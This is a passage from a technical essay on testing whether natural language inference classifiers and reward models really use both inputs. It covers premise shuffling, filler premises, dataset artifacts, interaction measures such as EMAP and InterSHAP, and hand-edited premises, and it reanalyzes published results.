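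Mao and colleagues also propose a way to estimate how much of a gap comes from the responses alone. Their "prompt-free" gap is the number *d* for which

average over prompts x of σ(gap under x − d) = 1/2,

where σ is the function that turns a gap into a probability of preference. After subtracting *d*, the model favors neither response on average. The average gives more weight to prompts that could plausibly have led to these two responses, which makes it less dependent on absurd combinations than an ordinary shuffle. But it still describes an average over prompts, so it can't show how the model arrived at its preference under the original one.

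Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) directly compared wrong and missing prompts in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*. They had a language model write several solutions to each math problem and a reward model pick one. They then measured how often the chosen solution was correct when the reward model was given the right question, no question, or a question from another problem.

| Reward model | Right question | No question | Wrong question | No reward model |
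|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on final answers | 35.2% | 32.2% | 24.0% | 24.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on individual steps | 33.0% | 31.1% | 23.2% | 24.8% |
| Skywork 1.5B | 66.5% | 66.1% | 65.4% | 64.4% |
| Skywork 7B | 67.4% | 67.2% | 64.7% | 64.4% |

*Averages over four math benchmarks. The Llama reward models chose from eight solutions and the Skywork models from 16.*

With the right question, the first reward model improved accuracy by 10.4 points. It kept 7.4 of those points without any question, but lost the whole gain with a wrong one. The model could therefore choose fairly well from the solutions alone, but a wrong question disrupted its choice. Someone who had only shuffled the questions might have missed this and concluded that the model could learn nothing useful from the solutions. The differences for the Skywork models are small, and without error bars, some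 could be noise.

Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly check whether a solution is coherent and that understanding the question matters less than people assume. But giving the models a wrong question strongly affects their scores, which shows that they do use the question. Changing only the numbers in a question shifted the 1.5B Skywork model's scores even more than swapping in another question did, especially on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems.

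Anyone repeating the experiment should give all solutions to a problem the same wrong question. If each solution gets a different one, some will score higher merely because of the question they received. The reward model's choice could then look random even if it ranked the solutions well under any single question.

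## What accuracy near chance leaves open

A classifier may be reasoning from both sentences if it gets 90% of the original pairs right and 33% of the shuffled ones. But other kinds of classifier would get the same scores, including some that never compare the sentences.

In *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks*, Aspillaga, Carvallo and Araujo (2020) drew this conclusion from a test similar to premise shuffling. They trained five models on MultiNLI, then deleted the premise from every test pair.

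| Model | Both sentences | Premise deleted |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| XLNet | 89.2% | 35.4% |
| BERT | 86.0% | 35.5% |
| Stacked BiLSTM | 74.2% | 45.2% |
| BiLSTM | 70.2% | 37.4% |

*Accuracy on kinds of text that also occur in the training data. The most common label makes up 35.4% of these examples.*

The top three are pretrained language models, and the BiLSTMs are older networks. Aspillaga and colleagues concluded that the pretrained models relate the two sentences and do not exploit artifacts.

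The pretrained models' scores almost exactly equal the share of the most common label. A model would get such a score if it gave that label to nearly every pair that lacked a premise. Readers could not infer from this default answer how the model labels complete pairs. Counting how often each model predicted each label would show whether the models did this.

In another experiment in the same paper, the hypothesis's wording strongly affected the answers when the premise was present. Adding "and false is not true" to every hypothesis lowered RoBERTa's accuracy from 90.0% to 59.0%, while adding "and true is true" five times to every premise lowered it only to 87.5%. This isn't clear evidence of reliance on artifacts either. A classifier that had learned to associate negation with contradiction should have predicted contradiction more often, but most of the errors were confusions between entailment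 and neutral.

### Seven ways to score one third

The table below gives seven decision rules and the accuracies they produce, assuming three equally common labels and fully random re-pairing. All the figures follow from the rules by calculation, except the 70%, which is roughly what hypothesis-only classifiers score on SNLI. (A score can also be near one third because the test set is too small to show a difference, or because the control randomizes the labels and any classifier would score there.)

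| How the classifier decides | Original accuracy | Shuffled accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Compares the sentences correctly and calls unrelated pairs neutral | 100% | about 33% |
| Reads only the premise, which gives the label away | 100% | 33% |
| Looks up a combination of two code words, one in each sentence | 100% | 33% |
| Uses hypothesis cues for related pairs and calls unrelated pairs neutral | 70% | 33% |
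| Compares related pairs correctly and judges unrelated ones by whether the hypothesis sounds familiar | 100% | 33% |
| Compares related pairs correctly and follows hypothesis cues in unrelated ones, on a test set where the cues are right a third of the time | 100% | 33% |
| Always gives the same label | 33% | 33% |

The flip rate doesn't separate these classifiers well. If a classifier gets every original pair right, its prediction changes exactly when the new prediction doesn't match the original label, so the flip rate is 100% minus the shuffled accuracy. That is about 67% for all five classifiers with 100% original accuracy. The classifier with 70% original accuracy also has a flip rate of 67%, provided it originally predicts each label equally often. Only the constant classifier differs, with a flip rate of zero, but its original accuracy already distinguishes it from the others.

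### Reliance on the premise alone

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, built an extreme case from SNLI. They made three copies of each example, gave each copy a different label, and replaced its premise with the name of that label. The hypothesis "Animals are outdoors", for example, appears once each with the premises "Entailment", "Neutral" and "Contradiction". A hypothesis-only classifier can't beat chance, because every hypothesis appears equally often with each label, but a classifier that reads the one-word premise gets 100%.

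Feng and colleagues were studying what hypothesis-only baselines miss and did not shuffle this dataset, but the result can be calculated. After a random shuffle, the new premise is equally likely to be any of the three label words, so it matches the hypothesis's original label one time in three. Accuracy therefore falls from 100% to 33%, even though the classifier uses only the premise.

The calculation allows shuffling to give a hypothesis the same word it had before. The dataset has only three different premises, so excluding such matches would leave only wrong label words, and accuracy would be 0%.

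No classifier can reach high accuracy on SNLI from the premise alone, since each premise occurs with all three labels. In fact-checking datasets, where the claim corresponds to the hypothesis and the evidence to the premise, nothing rules out high accuracy from the evidence alone. Hansen, Hansen and Chaves Lima (2021), in *Automatic Fake News Detection*, trained models to rate political claims using evidence from the web. The evidence for each claim was the text of its top ten Google results, excluding results from the site the claim came from.

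| Model | Claim only | Evidence only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.255 | 0.299 | 0.304 |
| LSTM | 0.237 | 0.295 | 0.294 |
| BERT | 0.282 | 0.359 | 0.292 |

*Scores on claims from the site PolitiFact, which uses six labels from "pants on fire!" to "true". The measure is macro F1, which gives every label equal weight. A perfect model would score 1.*

Two of the models did about as well with the evidence alone as with both texts, and BERT did clearly better with the evidence alone. Hansen and colleagues suspect that a claim's truth influences what a search for it returns. For example, pages about a well-known false claim may contain the word "hoax", however the claim is worded.

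Hansen and colleagues conclude that models given both texts do not learn to reason. This doesn't follow from the table alone, because the evidence-only models are separate models and have the same limit as a hypothesis-only baseline. But they also removed the search results step by step from the input of the models trained on both texts. The scores of the random forest and the LSTM fell quickly, while BERT's hardly changed. The two-text BERT therefore made little use of the evidence, although BERT could have scored higher from the evidence alone. Shuffling the evidence would probably greatly reduce the accuracy of the random forest and the LSTM, and a reader could easily take this as a sign that these models compare claims with evidence.

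Ananthula and Kumarappan measured a similar case directly. One of their datasets contains mathematical proofs, each with a short explanation of why it works or fails and a label for whether the proof checker Lean accepts it. A consistency head that took its input from the explanation was right on every ordinary example. They then paired accepted proofs with explanations of failure, and rejected proofs with explanations of success. The head gave the label that matched the explanation almost every time and the proof's own label about 1% of the time.

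Every swap reversed the label, so the score fell almost to zero. If the explanations were instead drawn at random and the two labels were equally common, about half of the new explanations would match the proof's label by chance. Accuracy would then fall from 100% to the chance level of 50%, as it would for a head that compared the explanation with the proof.

### A shortcut that needs both sentences

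A premise-only baseline would expose the label words at once. Feng and colleagues therefore designed another version of SNLI in which neither sentence gives the label away. They added one code word to each premise (A, C or E) and one to each hypothesis (B, D or F), chosen so that the two together determine the label:

| | Hypothesis has B | Hypothesis has D | Hypothesis has F |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Premise has A** | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
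| **Premise has C** | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| **Premise has E** | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Each row and each column contains every label once. If the nine combinations are equally common, all three labels are equally likely given only the premise's code word or only the hypothesis's. A classifier that has memorized the grid gets 100% accuracy.

If a hypothesis has the code word B and the label entailment, its premise had A. After the shuffle, the new premise is equally likely to have A, C or E, so the classifier predicts entailment, contradiction or neutral respectively and matches the old label one time in three. The same is true of the other eight combinations, because each column contains all three labels. Shuffled accuracy is therefore 33%. This figure is also calculated, because Feng and colleagues did not run a shuffle on this dataset either.

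This classifier passes a hypothesis-only test, a premise-only test and the shuffle. Its answers depend on both sentences in every example, but they would be the same if the rest of each sentence were gibberish.

Real datasets contain patterns similar to the code words, but weaker. Feng and colleagues looked for one in the original SNLI by giving BERT the hypothesis and only the last noun of the premise.

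| Input to BERT | Accuracy on SNLI |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | 70.1% |
| Hypothesis and the premise's last noun | 74.6% |
| Both full sentences | 88.3% |

The noun adds 4.5 points, a quarter of what the whole premise adds. For example, given only the hypothesis "The young boy is crying", BERT wrongly predicted entailment. With the word "camera" added, it correctly predicted contradiction. The most similar training examples had premises such as "A happy child smiles at the camera", paired with false statements that a child was crying.

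Feng and colleagues call this an artifact because the noun seems useless to a person. That is convincing for "camera", which doesn't rule out crying. It is less convincing for another of their examples, where the noun "train" helps the model label "A boy is playing with toys" as entailed. The full premise mentions a toy train, which is a toy, so some of the 4.5 points may come from sensible guesses about the missing words.

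Word overlap is a simpler pattern that depends on both sentences. Gururangan and colleagues found that the premise contains every word of the hypothesis in 8.8% of SNLI's entailments, but in 0.2% of the other examples. If the labels were equally common, the rule "if the premise contains all the hypothesis's words, answer entailment" would be right about 96% of the time it applied. A random premise rarely contains all those words, so the rule almost never applies after a shuffle. The rule applies to only about 3% of the original pairs, but a classifier could learn a graded version that covers more.

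At least one trained classifier seems to have learned something similar. Ignatev, Santeer and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Learn, Ground*, wrote premises such as "The girl who greets the dog laughs" and paired each with one hypothesis that follows ("The girl laughs") and one that doesn't ("The dog laughs"). Both hypotheses share the same number of words with the premise, and the second appears in it word for word. A RoBERTa model trained on NLI data got about 91% of their SNLI examples right but only 65.5% of these 200 pairs, where guessing gives 50%. Unfamiliar grammar may account for some of the errors, because photo captions rarely have this structure. Shuffling the premises can't reveal this weakness, whatever its cause, because it removes the word overlap along with the meaning.

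### Default labels and weak classifiers

A classifier that labels unrelated pairs neutral scores 33% on the shuffled pairs, whether it labels related pairs by comparing the two sentences or by using cues in the hypothesis. In the second case, it uses the premise only to detect whether the two sentences share a topic.

On SNLI, a classifier's accuracy before shuffling limits how much this explanation can account for. The best hypothesis-only classifiers score about 72%, so a classifier that scores 90% must get at least some of its correct answers by using more of the premise than its topic. The limit is weaker on datasets where hypothesis-only classifiers score higher. They reached 86% to 96% on the SNLI-style hypotheses that language models wrote for Proebsting and Poliak. A classifier could score 90% on such data and 33% after a shuffle without comparing what two related sentences say.

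The training data may even teach a classifier to recognize shuffled pairs. For example, the Spanish corpus that Kovatchev and Taulé built includes many re-paired sentences labeled neutral, most of them on the same topic. If a classifier trained on this corpus learns to recognize such pairs, it will score near chance on the shuffle, and probably on a topic-matched shuffle too. It would be correct to label unrelated pairs neutral, but the score would still leave open how the classifier tells entailment from contradiction.

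A very weak classifier can also produce a near-chance score. One that always answers "entailment" or guesses at random scores 33% before and after the shuffle. McKenna and colleagues, for example, first tried their three language models without worked examples in the prompt. The results were so poor, in some cases close to random, that they added four examples for the main experiments. Shuffling the premises in the first set-up would have given a near-chance score because the models already did poorly on the original pairs, regardless of which sentence they used.

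Reporting the original accuracy exposes the extreme cases. Between those extremes, a classifier whose accuracy falls from 42% to 34% has lost nearly all its accuracy above chance, but it started only nine points above chance. It may have learned almost nothing from either sentence.

### Using the hypothesis in ways that accuracy misses

The hypothesis can strongly influence the answers without raising accuracy if its influence is unrelated to the labels. In McKenna and colleagues' random-premise test, a realistic example, models were about twice as likely to answer "entail" when they classified the hypothesis as true. Suppose a classifier does this on shuffled pairs, and such hypotheses are equally common under all three labels. Its extra "entailment" answers are then right a third of the time, like random guesses, so shuffled accuracy stays at 33% even if the hypothesis's familiarity decides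 every answer.

Accuracy would rise above chance only if familiar hypotheses were labeled entailment more often than unfamiliar ones. Whether the shuffle detects this reliance therefore depends on the test set as well as the classifier.

Cues that do predict labels can also disappear from the total, if they mislead the classifier on some examples as much as they help on others. Let *e* be the share of easy hypotheses, those that a hypothesis-only classifier labels correctly. Suppose that, on unrelated pairs, the classifier under test gives the same answer as the hypothesis-only classifier in a share *q* of cases. In the rest, it gives an answer that is right a third of the time. Then

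accuracy on easy hypotheses = q + (1 − q)/3,
accuracy on hard hypotheses = (1 − q)/3,
overall shuffled accuracy = 1/3 + q(e − 1/3).

On all of SNLI, *e* is about 0.67, so a classifier that follows the cues half the time scores 50%. But if only a third of the hypotheses are easy, the last term is zero and the classifier scores 33% whatever *q* is. Dataset makers produce such a test set when they remove easy examples until a hypothesis-only baseline scores at chance. A classifier trained on SNLI might follow SNLI's cues for every hypothesis in that test set, getting all the easy ones right and all the hard ones wrong, and its shuffled accuracy would still be at chance.

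### The filler premise

Ignatev and colleagues published results that show some of this cancellation. They tested whether turning premises into pictures makes NLI less dependent on the wording of the hypothesis, using the image generator DALL-E 3 to draw each premise. One method measured how similar the picture was to each of the premise's three hypotheses, then labeled the most similar one entailment, the least similar contradiction and the remaining one neutral. Another gave the picture and the three hypotheses to GPT-4o and asked for the labels. For comparison, they used the RoBERTa model that had trouble with the laughing dog example.

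They tested all three on 276 easy and 285 hard hypotheses from SNLI, using the split that Gururangan and colleagues made. They then replaced every premise with the same filler premise, "Something is happening.", and scored the answers against the original labels.

| Method | Easy, real premise | Hard, real premise | Easy, filler | Hard, filler | All, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 98.9% | 83.1% | 51.4% | 28.1% | 39.6% |
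| Image similarity | 70.3% | 69.1% | 42.0% | 29.8% | 35.8% |
| Image and GPT-4o | 90.6% | 74.7% | 45.5% | 37.0% | 41.2% |

*The last column is calculated from the two before it, weighted by the number of hypotheses.*

For the image-similarity method, the pooled accuracy is (276 × 42.0% + 285 × 29.8%) / 561 = 35.8%. With 561 examples, the margin of error is about four points either way, so this score is not significantly different from one third. This does not show that the method ignores the hypothesis's wording, because its accuracy differs by 12.2 points between easy and hard hypotheses. The margin of error on that difference is about eight points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

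The formulas above fit this result well. With *q* = 0.122, they give 41.5% on the easy hypotheses and 29.3% on the hard ones, both within one percentage point of the measured values. They fit RoBERTa less closely, and they fit the GPT-4o method poorly because it scored above one third even on the hard hypotheses.

The hard hypotheses must still contain some of these cues, although Ignatev and colleagues describe them as cue-free. "Hard" only means that the fastText classifier got them wrong, and it often did so because a cue pointed to the wrong label. Gururangan and colleagues gave the example of the word "no". If you remove the contradictions that contain it, the remaining sentences with "no" are mostly neutral or entailed, and a classifier that associates "no" with contradiction will get them wrong. This explains how RoBERTa could score 28.1%, which is below chance.

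The pooled score also depends on the mix of easy and hard examples. In this sample, 49% of the hypotheses are easy, compared with 67% in the full SNLI test set. With the full set's proportions, the same accuracies would average 38.0% for image similarity and 43.7% for RoBERTa, so the dependence on wording would have been easier to see.

The gap for image similarity also has a less worrying explanation than learned artifacts. Ignatev and colleagues did not train the method on NLI labels, so it could not have learned that "nobody" goes with contradiction. The method labels the most similar hypothesis as entailment, and a general hypothesis such as "There are people outdoors" probably resembles almost any picture more than a specific hypothesis does. Since general hypotheses are often entailments in SNLI, this alone would raise the method's score on the easy examples.

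#### What the filler test shares with shuffling

Both tests remove the premise's information about the label but keep each hypothesis with its original label, so accuracy above chance has to come from the hypothesis. The same explanations for a near-chance score apply to both. A classifier can also have a default label for filler pairs. Ignatev and colleagues noticed a tendency to answer "contradiction" for most of them, although a premise as vague as "Something is happening" contradicts hardly anything.

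A test with a filler premise needs only one run, never pairs a hypothesis with its own premise, and almost always makes neutral the correct new label. But its result depends on a single sentence, which may be unlike any premise in the training data, whereas shuffling averages over thousands of ordinary premises. Another filler, or no premise at all, might give different results. RoBERTa scored almost exactly the majority share when Aspillaga and colleagues deleted the premises from MultiNLI, but the RoBERTa in this experiment still clearly depended on SNLI's cues. The datasets and training also differed, so the comparison doesn't show which change caused the different results.

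For the image methods, the filler test resembles a shuffle because the generator has to produce a particular scene for "something", so each hypothesis is paired with an unrelated picture. Ignatev and colleagues found that predictions could change substantially from one picture to another, and they averaged the accuracies over five pictures.

Large differences between groups also occur with real premises, and a single score for the whole dataset doesn't show them. McKenna and colleagues divided the original Levy/Holt pairs according to whether the model's memory of the hypothesis agreed with the correct label. On a scale where 0 is random and 100 is perfect, GPT-3.5 scored 85.0 when memory agreed and 10.8 when it didn't. LLaMA-65B scored 65.5 and 8.1.

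### What a near-chance score does establish

When original accuracy is high, near-chance accuracy after shuffling the premises still proves that the predictions depend on the premise, because accuracy can't fall that far unless many predictions change.

Srikanth and Rudinger describe use of the full input as a necessary condition for inference, but they do not try to define a sufficient one. The fall in accuracy shows only that the classifier uses the premise, which is less than their condition requires. A classifier that used only Feng and colleagues' label words would lose just as much accuracy.

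A near-chance score also shows that cues in the hypothesis do not account for the classifier's overall accuracy on unrelated pairs. The strength of this conclusion depends on the share of easy hypotheses. On the full SNLI test set, the formula for *q* implies that a classifier within two points of chance follows the cues in at most about 6% of shuffled pairs. In a sample like Ignatev and colleagues', the limit would be about 13%, and in a test set where only a third of the hypotheses are easy, a classifier that close to chance could follow the cues in any share of pairs.

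## Follow-up tests that separate the explanations

Several follow-up tests can narrow down why a classifier scored near chance. Some need only saved predictions, while the most informative one needs people to rewrite premises. It makes sense to start with the tests that use saved predictions, since they may settle the question.

| Test | Extra cost | Explanation it can exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Saved predictions | none | a constant answer, or reliance on the premise alone |
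| Blank inputs | up to two runs | reliance on the premise alone |
| Averages over all re-pairings | up to n² predictions | adding up separate cues from each sentence |
| Edited premises | several minutes' work per example | using the premise only to recognize the topic |

### What the saved predictions show

The tester can compute four things from the saved predictions: the confusion matrix (the table of old labels against predicted ones), the share of each predicted label, the flip rate, and the premise-label score (accuracy against the donor's label). The table below applies them to five ways a classifier can score one third after a shuffle. The premise-only and code-word classifiers are the ones that solve the artificial datasets of Feng and colleagues. All figures are for three equally common labels.

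| How the classifier decides | Predictions on shuffled pairs | Flip rate | Premise-label score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the same label | all one label | 0% | 33% |
| Reads only the premise, which gives the label away | an even mix | 67% | 100% |
| Looks up two code words, one in each sentence | an even mix | 67% | 33% |
| Compares the sentences and calls unrelated pairs neutral | nearly all neutral | 67% | 33% |
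| Uses hypothesis cues and calls unrelated pairs neutral | all neutral | 67% | 33% |

A flip rate of zero gives away the constant answer, and a high premise-label score gives away reliance on the premise alone. The mix of predicted labels distinguishes the code-word shortcut from a default label. A random caption hardly ever entails a hypothesis, so a classifier that compares meanings should answer "entailment" for very few shuffled pairs. If it does so for a third of them, something other than meaning is deciding the answers. (A classifier that guesses at random also produces an even mix, but its original accuracy is low.)

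The last two rows of the table are almost identical, so saved predictions can't distinguish a classifier that compares sentences from one that uses the premise only to recognize the topic. Accuracy on the original pairs helps distinguish them if it is well above what a hypothesis-only classifier can reach. Otherwise the tester has to edit premises.

It also helps to split the confusion matrix by whether the hypothesis is easy or hard or, for a language model, by whether the model labels the hypothesis true without the premise, as McKenna and colleagues did.

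A prediction can flip for reasons unrelated to the premise, because a language model can give different answers to the same input even at temperature zero, the setting at which it always picks the most likely next token. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites an experiment in which Thinking Machines Lab ran the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero on a large open-weight model and got 80 different completions. All 1,000 were identical once the lab used software whose arithmetic doesn't depend on how requests are batched.

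A one-word label has fewer chances to vary than a long completion. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured how much single-token probabilities vary and found the variation negligible near 0 and 1 but significant between 0.2 and 0.8. Random flips should therefore occur mostly in examples where the classifier is undecided.

A repeat run on the original pairs shows how many labels change through noise alone. If 1% of the labels change on the repeat run and 60% change after the shuffle, the noise doesn't matter. If the figures are 3% and 4%, the tester can't yet say that the classifier uses the premise. The classifier may also be less certain about shuffled pairs than about the original ones, so a careful tester repeats the shuffled run too.

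### Permuting each side of SNLI

In *SHAPE*, Hu, Li and Zhou (2022) permuted both the premises and the hypotheses of SNLI. They trained four small transformers that differed in where they combined the two sentences. Early fusion joins the sentences before the network processes them, and late fusion processes them separately and combines the results at the end. Dense fusion mixes them at every layer, and dynamic fusion does the same with learned weights.

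They reported perceptual scores in the version that Gat and colleagues call model normalization, where the drop in accuracy is divided by the original accuracy. The permuted accuracies are therefore

permuted accuracy = original accuracy × (1 − perceptual score).

For early fusion with permuted premises, this is 82.47% × (1 − 0.4289) = 47.1%.

| Model | Original accuracy | Premises permuted | Hypotheses permuted |
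|---|---|---|---|
| Early fusion | 82.5% | 47.1% | 33.1% |
| Late fusion | 69.8% | 64.9% | 33.3% |
| Dense fusion | 84.9% | 44.5% | 33.1% |
| Dynamic fusion | 85.0% | 43.9% | 33.1% |

*The label stays with the sentence that was not permuted.*

With permuted premises, all four models scored well above one third, so all of them use the hypothesis. All four also lost accuracy, so they use the premise too. But late fusion lost only five points. Its 64.9% is close to the 66.3% of a transformer that Hu and colleagues trained on hypotheses alone, and they conclude that late fusion mostly ignores the premise.

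The last column looks like a finding, but any classifier would score one third there, because each SNLI premise occurs once with every label. After the permutation, these three rows have the same premise and random hypotheses. The classifier therefore has the same probabilities q of predicting each label in all three rows, and its expected accuracy is

(q(entailment) + q(neutral) + q(contradiction)) / 3 = 1/3.

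The perceptual score for the hypothesis is then just the original accuracy in another form. For early fusion, 1 − 33.3/82.5 gives 59.6%, close to the published 59.8%. Hu and colleagues take the hypothesis's higher scores to mean that it matters more to the predictions. This is true in the narrow sense that an SNLI hypothesis alone reveals more than a premise alone, but the dataset's design guarantees that.

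Permuting the hypotheses gives the same result, apart from sampling error, as the premise-label score of an ordinary premise shuffle, because in both cases the pairs are random and the label belongs to the premise. A tester who has saved the shuffle's predictions doesn't need another run.

#### Within and across labels

Hu and colleagues also restricted where the new sentence could come from. When they permuted hypotheses, early fusion scored 47.5% if the new hypothesis came from an example with the same label and 26.0% if it came from one with a different label. The gap comes from cues in the hypotheses. A hypothesis written as a contradiction pulls the prediction toward "contradiction", which raises accuracy when the premise's label is also contradiction and lowers it otherwise.

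A third of random donors share the label and two thirds don't, so the two results should average to the unrestricted one:

(47.5% + 2 × 26.0%) / 3 = 33.2%.

On a dataset with balanced premises, this average has to be one third, so the across-label score follows from the within-label score and adds no information. (The across-label figure published for late fusion does not average correctly with its other scores, so it is safer to disregard it.)

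The within-label score of 47.5% is also nearly the same as the 47.1% from permuting premises at random. In SNLI, the premise alone does not predict the label, so taking the new premise from an example with the same label makes no difference.

Within-label results are more useful when premises can reveal the label. On Feng and colleagues' dataset with label words as premises, a classifier that reads those words would score 33% after a random shuffle and 100% after a within-label one. A classifier that looks up their code words would score 33% on both. The tester can get a within-label score from the saved predictions by scoring only the third of shuffled pairs whose two sentences came from examples with the same label.

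### Measures of interaction

A classifier could use both sentences without relating them. It might add up separate cues, for example a point toward "contradiction" for "nobody" in the hypothesis and another for a long premise. Interaction measures are meant to detect whether the effect of one sentence depends on the other.

**SHAPE's cooperation score.** Hu and colleagues define cooperation in terms of four accuracies:

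C = V(P, H) − V(P, 0) − V(0, H) + V(0, 0).

V(P, H) is the accuracy with both sentences. V(P, 0) is the accuracy when zeros replace H, and V(0, H) is the accuracy when zeros replace P. V(0, 0), with both missing, is the accuracy of always giving the most common label. C is zero if the gain over this baseline from having both sentences equals the sum of the gains from having each one alone.

If the label-word classifier guesses evenly when the premise is blank, its score is C = 100 − 100 − 33 + 33 = 0. For the code-word classifier, C = 100 − 33 − 33 + 33 = 67 points. A classifier that compares the sentences perfectly, and scores at chance when either is blank, also gets 67. We can therefore use the cooperation score to detect reliance on the premise alone, but not to distinguish a code-word shortcut from a real comparison.

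On SNLI the formula becomes simpler. Balanced premises mean that V(P, 0) is one third, and V(0, 0) is one third too, so these two terms cancel:

C = V(P, H) − V(0, H).

Cooperation is then the drop in accuracy when the premise is blank. The scores in the paper appear to be divided by the original accuracy, although the formula doesn't include that division. Converted back to accuracy points, cooperation is about 35 for early fusion, 7 for late fusion, and 43 to 44 for the other two models. These are nearly the same as the drops from permuting premises, so on SNLI the measure adds little to the shuffle test.

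**EMAP.** Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, work with the classifier's outputs instead of its accuracy. Their method, EMAP (empirical multimodally-additive projection), takes the raw score for each label and finds the closest approximation that only adds a contribution from one input to a contribution from the other. They developed it for images and text but name premises and hypotheses as a possible use. For NLI the approximation is

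f̂(P_i, H_i) = average over j of f(P_i, H_j) + average over j of f(P_j, H_i) − average over j and k of f(P_j, H_k).

The first term is the premise's average score over all hypotheses, the second is the hypothesis's average over all premises, and the third is the overall average. (One equation in the paper adds the last term, but the algorithm and the proof subtract it.) Hessel and Lee prove that no other additive function has a smaller squared error over all the re-paired examples. The tester then compares the accuracy of f̂ and f.

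Take two premises, "A man naps on a sofa" and "A man jogs in a park", and two hypotheses, "The man is asleep" and "The man is awake". Suppose one classifier compares the sentences and another has merely learned that "asleep" goes with contradiction. Their scores for entailment could be:

| Premise and hypothesis | Comparing: f | Comparing: f̂ | Using the cue: f | Using the cue: f̂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
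| naps, asleep | +2 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| naps, awake | −2 | 0 | +2 | +2 |
| jogs, asleep | −2 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| jogs, awake | +2 | 0 | +2 | +2 |

The comparing classifier's scores average to zero for every premise and every hypothesis, so the approximation is zero everywhere and its accuracy falls to chance. The approximation is exact for the classifier that uses the cue, so accuracy doesn't change.

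Hessel and Lee first checked EMAP on artificial data where only the combination of two inputs determined the label. A neural network scored 99.0%, while its additive approximation scored 53.8%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Replacing LXMERT, the visual question answering model, with its additive approximation lowered the score from 70.3% to 40.5% on a dataset balanced to require both image and question.

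They then tried seven tasks on social media posts with pictures, which nobody had balanced in this way. On one task, predicting the sentiment of tweets, a classifier able to relate text to image scored 80.9%, and a purely additive one scored 76.1%. The first classifier's own additive approximation scored 80.7%, so almost none of its advantage came from interactions between text and image. Comparing only the two classifiers would have suggested otherwise. Results were similar for all but one of the seven tasks.

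EMAP has limits as a follow-up to premise shuffling:

- It excludes only additive shortcuts. The code-word classifier's approximation would fall to chance, just like that of a classifier that compares meanings.
- Nearly all of the re-paired examples are unrelated. A classifier that uses hypothesis cues on related pairs and calls the rest neutral would have an approximation that almost always says "neutral". Its accuracy would drop sharply, even though it uses the premise only to recognize the topic.
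- An unchanged accuracy doesn't prove that the classifier fails to combine the inputs. With two yes/no inputs there are 16 possible yes/no rules, and additive functions can reproduce 14 of them. The exceptions are "the inputs match" and "the inputs differ".
- It needs n² predictions, about 97 million for SNLI's test set. Hessel and Lee suggest using random samples of 500 examples when the full calculation is too expensive, which takes 250,000 predictions per sample.

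**Interaction without accuracy.** Both measures ask whether interactions improve accuracy, so they can miss interactions that don't. Wenderoth, Hemker and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Models*, proposed a score called InterSHAP that needs no labels. For two inputs, its interaction term is half of

f(P, H) − f(P, 0) − f(0, H) + f(0, 0),

where f is now the model's output. InterSHAP is the share of the model's behavior that such interactions account for.

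*Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP* (2026) gives an example in which the model outputs 1.05 with both inputs, 0.4 and 0.6 with each input alone, and 0 with neither. The interaction is (1.05 − 0.4 − 0.6 + 0) / 2 = 0.025, only about 2.4% of the total. The study also checked that its results held when it replaced a missing input with average values, zeros or a random patient's data, a sensible precaution with any of these measures.

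Wenderoth and colleagues compared the three measures on artificial data with two inputs, using a trained neural network.

| What determines the label | SHAPE cooperation | Drop under EMAP | InterSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One input alone | 16.5 | 0 | 0.2% |
| Only the combination | 27.6 | 43.5 | 98.0% |
| Either input, since both carry the same information | −47.1 | 1.8 | 38.6% |
| Nothing | 15.1 | 0.6 | 57.8% |

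*The first two measures are in points of F1, an accuracy measure.*

SHAPE's score of 16.5 in the first row is a false alarm. The score in the third row is negative because SHAPE's formula subtracts almost the full accuracy twice when each input is enough on its own. In the last row, the network had nothing useful to learn but still combined its inputs, and only InterSHAP clearly detected this. A high InterSHAP score therefore doesn't mean the interaction helps, so a tester should report accuracy alongside it.

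### Editing the premise

None of these tests can rule out that the classifier relies on cues in the hypothesis and uses the premise only to check that the topics match. To rule that out, the tester has to change what the premise implies about the hypothesis while keeping the topic the same, as Srikanth and Rudinger did when they rewrote 300 SNLI premises by hand.

In one example, the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicts a premise about a girl walking an ox in a green field. The new premise has the girl sitting on an ox that carries her through the Sahara, so it entails the hypothesis.

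One of the two researchers rewrote the premises, and the other labeled the edited pairs without seeing the old or the intended label. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.78 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. There were 50 examples for each of the six possible label changes. The RoBERTa trained on both sentences gave the new label this often:

| Original label | New label: entailment | New label: neutral | New label: contradiction |
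|---|---|---|---|
| entailment | – | 76% | 76% |
| neutral | 42% | – | 78% |
| contradiction | 90% | 78% | – |

The average is 73%. With 50 examples per cell, the margins of error are between 8 and 14 points, so most of the differences could be due to chance. The 42% is clearly lower than the rest. In these cases the classifier often kept predicting "neutral", perhaps because neutral hypotheses often add details that it had learned to associate with that label.

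They also edited 300 examples from a related task in which a third sentence, the update, makes a hypothesis more or less likely. They rewrote the hypothesis and kept the update. The classifier gave the new answer in 76% of cases where the update had originally weakened the hypothesis and in 75% of cases where it had strengthened it.

Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a high hypothesis-only score is a warning sign that a model trained on both sentences might be ignoring the premise, but not proof that it is.

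#### A harder set of edits

The earlier *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2019) reported less favorable results. Crowd workers rewrote SNLI premises twice, once to fit each of the other two labels. BERT, trained on all of SNLI, scored 90.4% on the original pairs and 54.3% on 800 pairs with rewritten premises.

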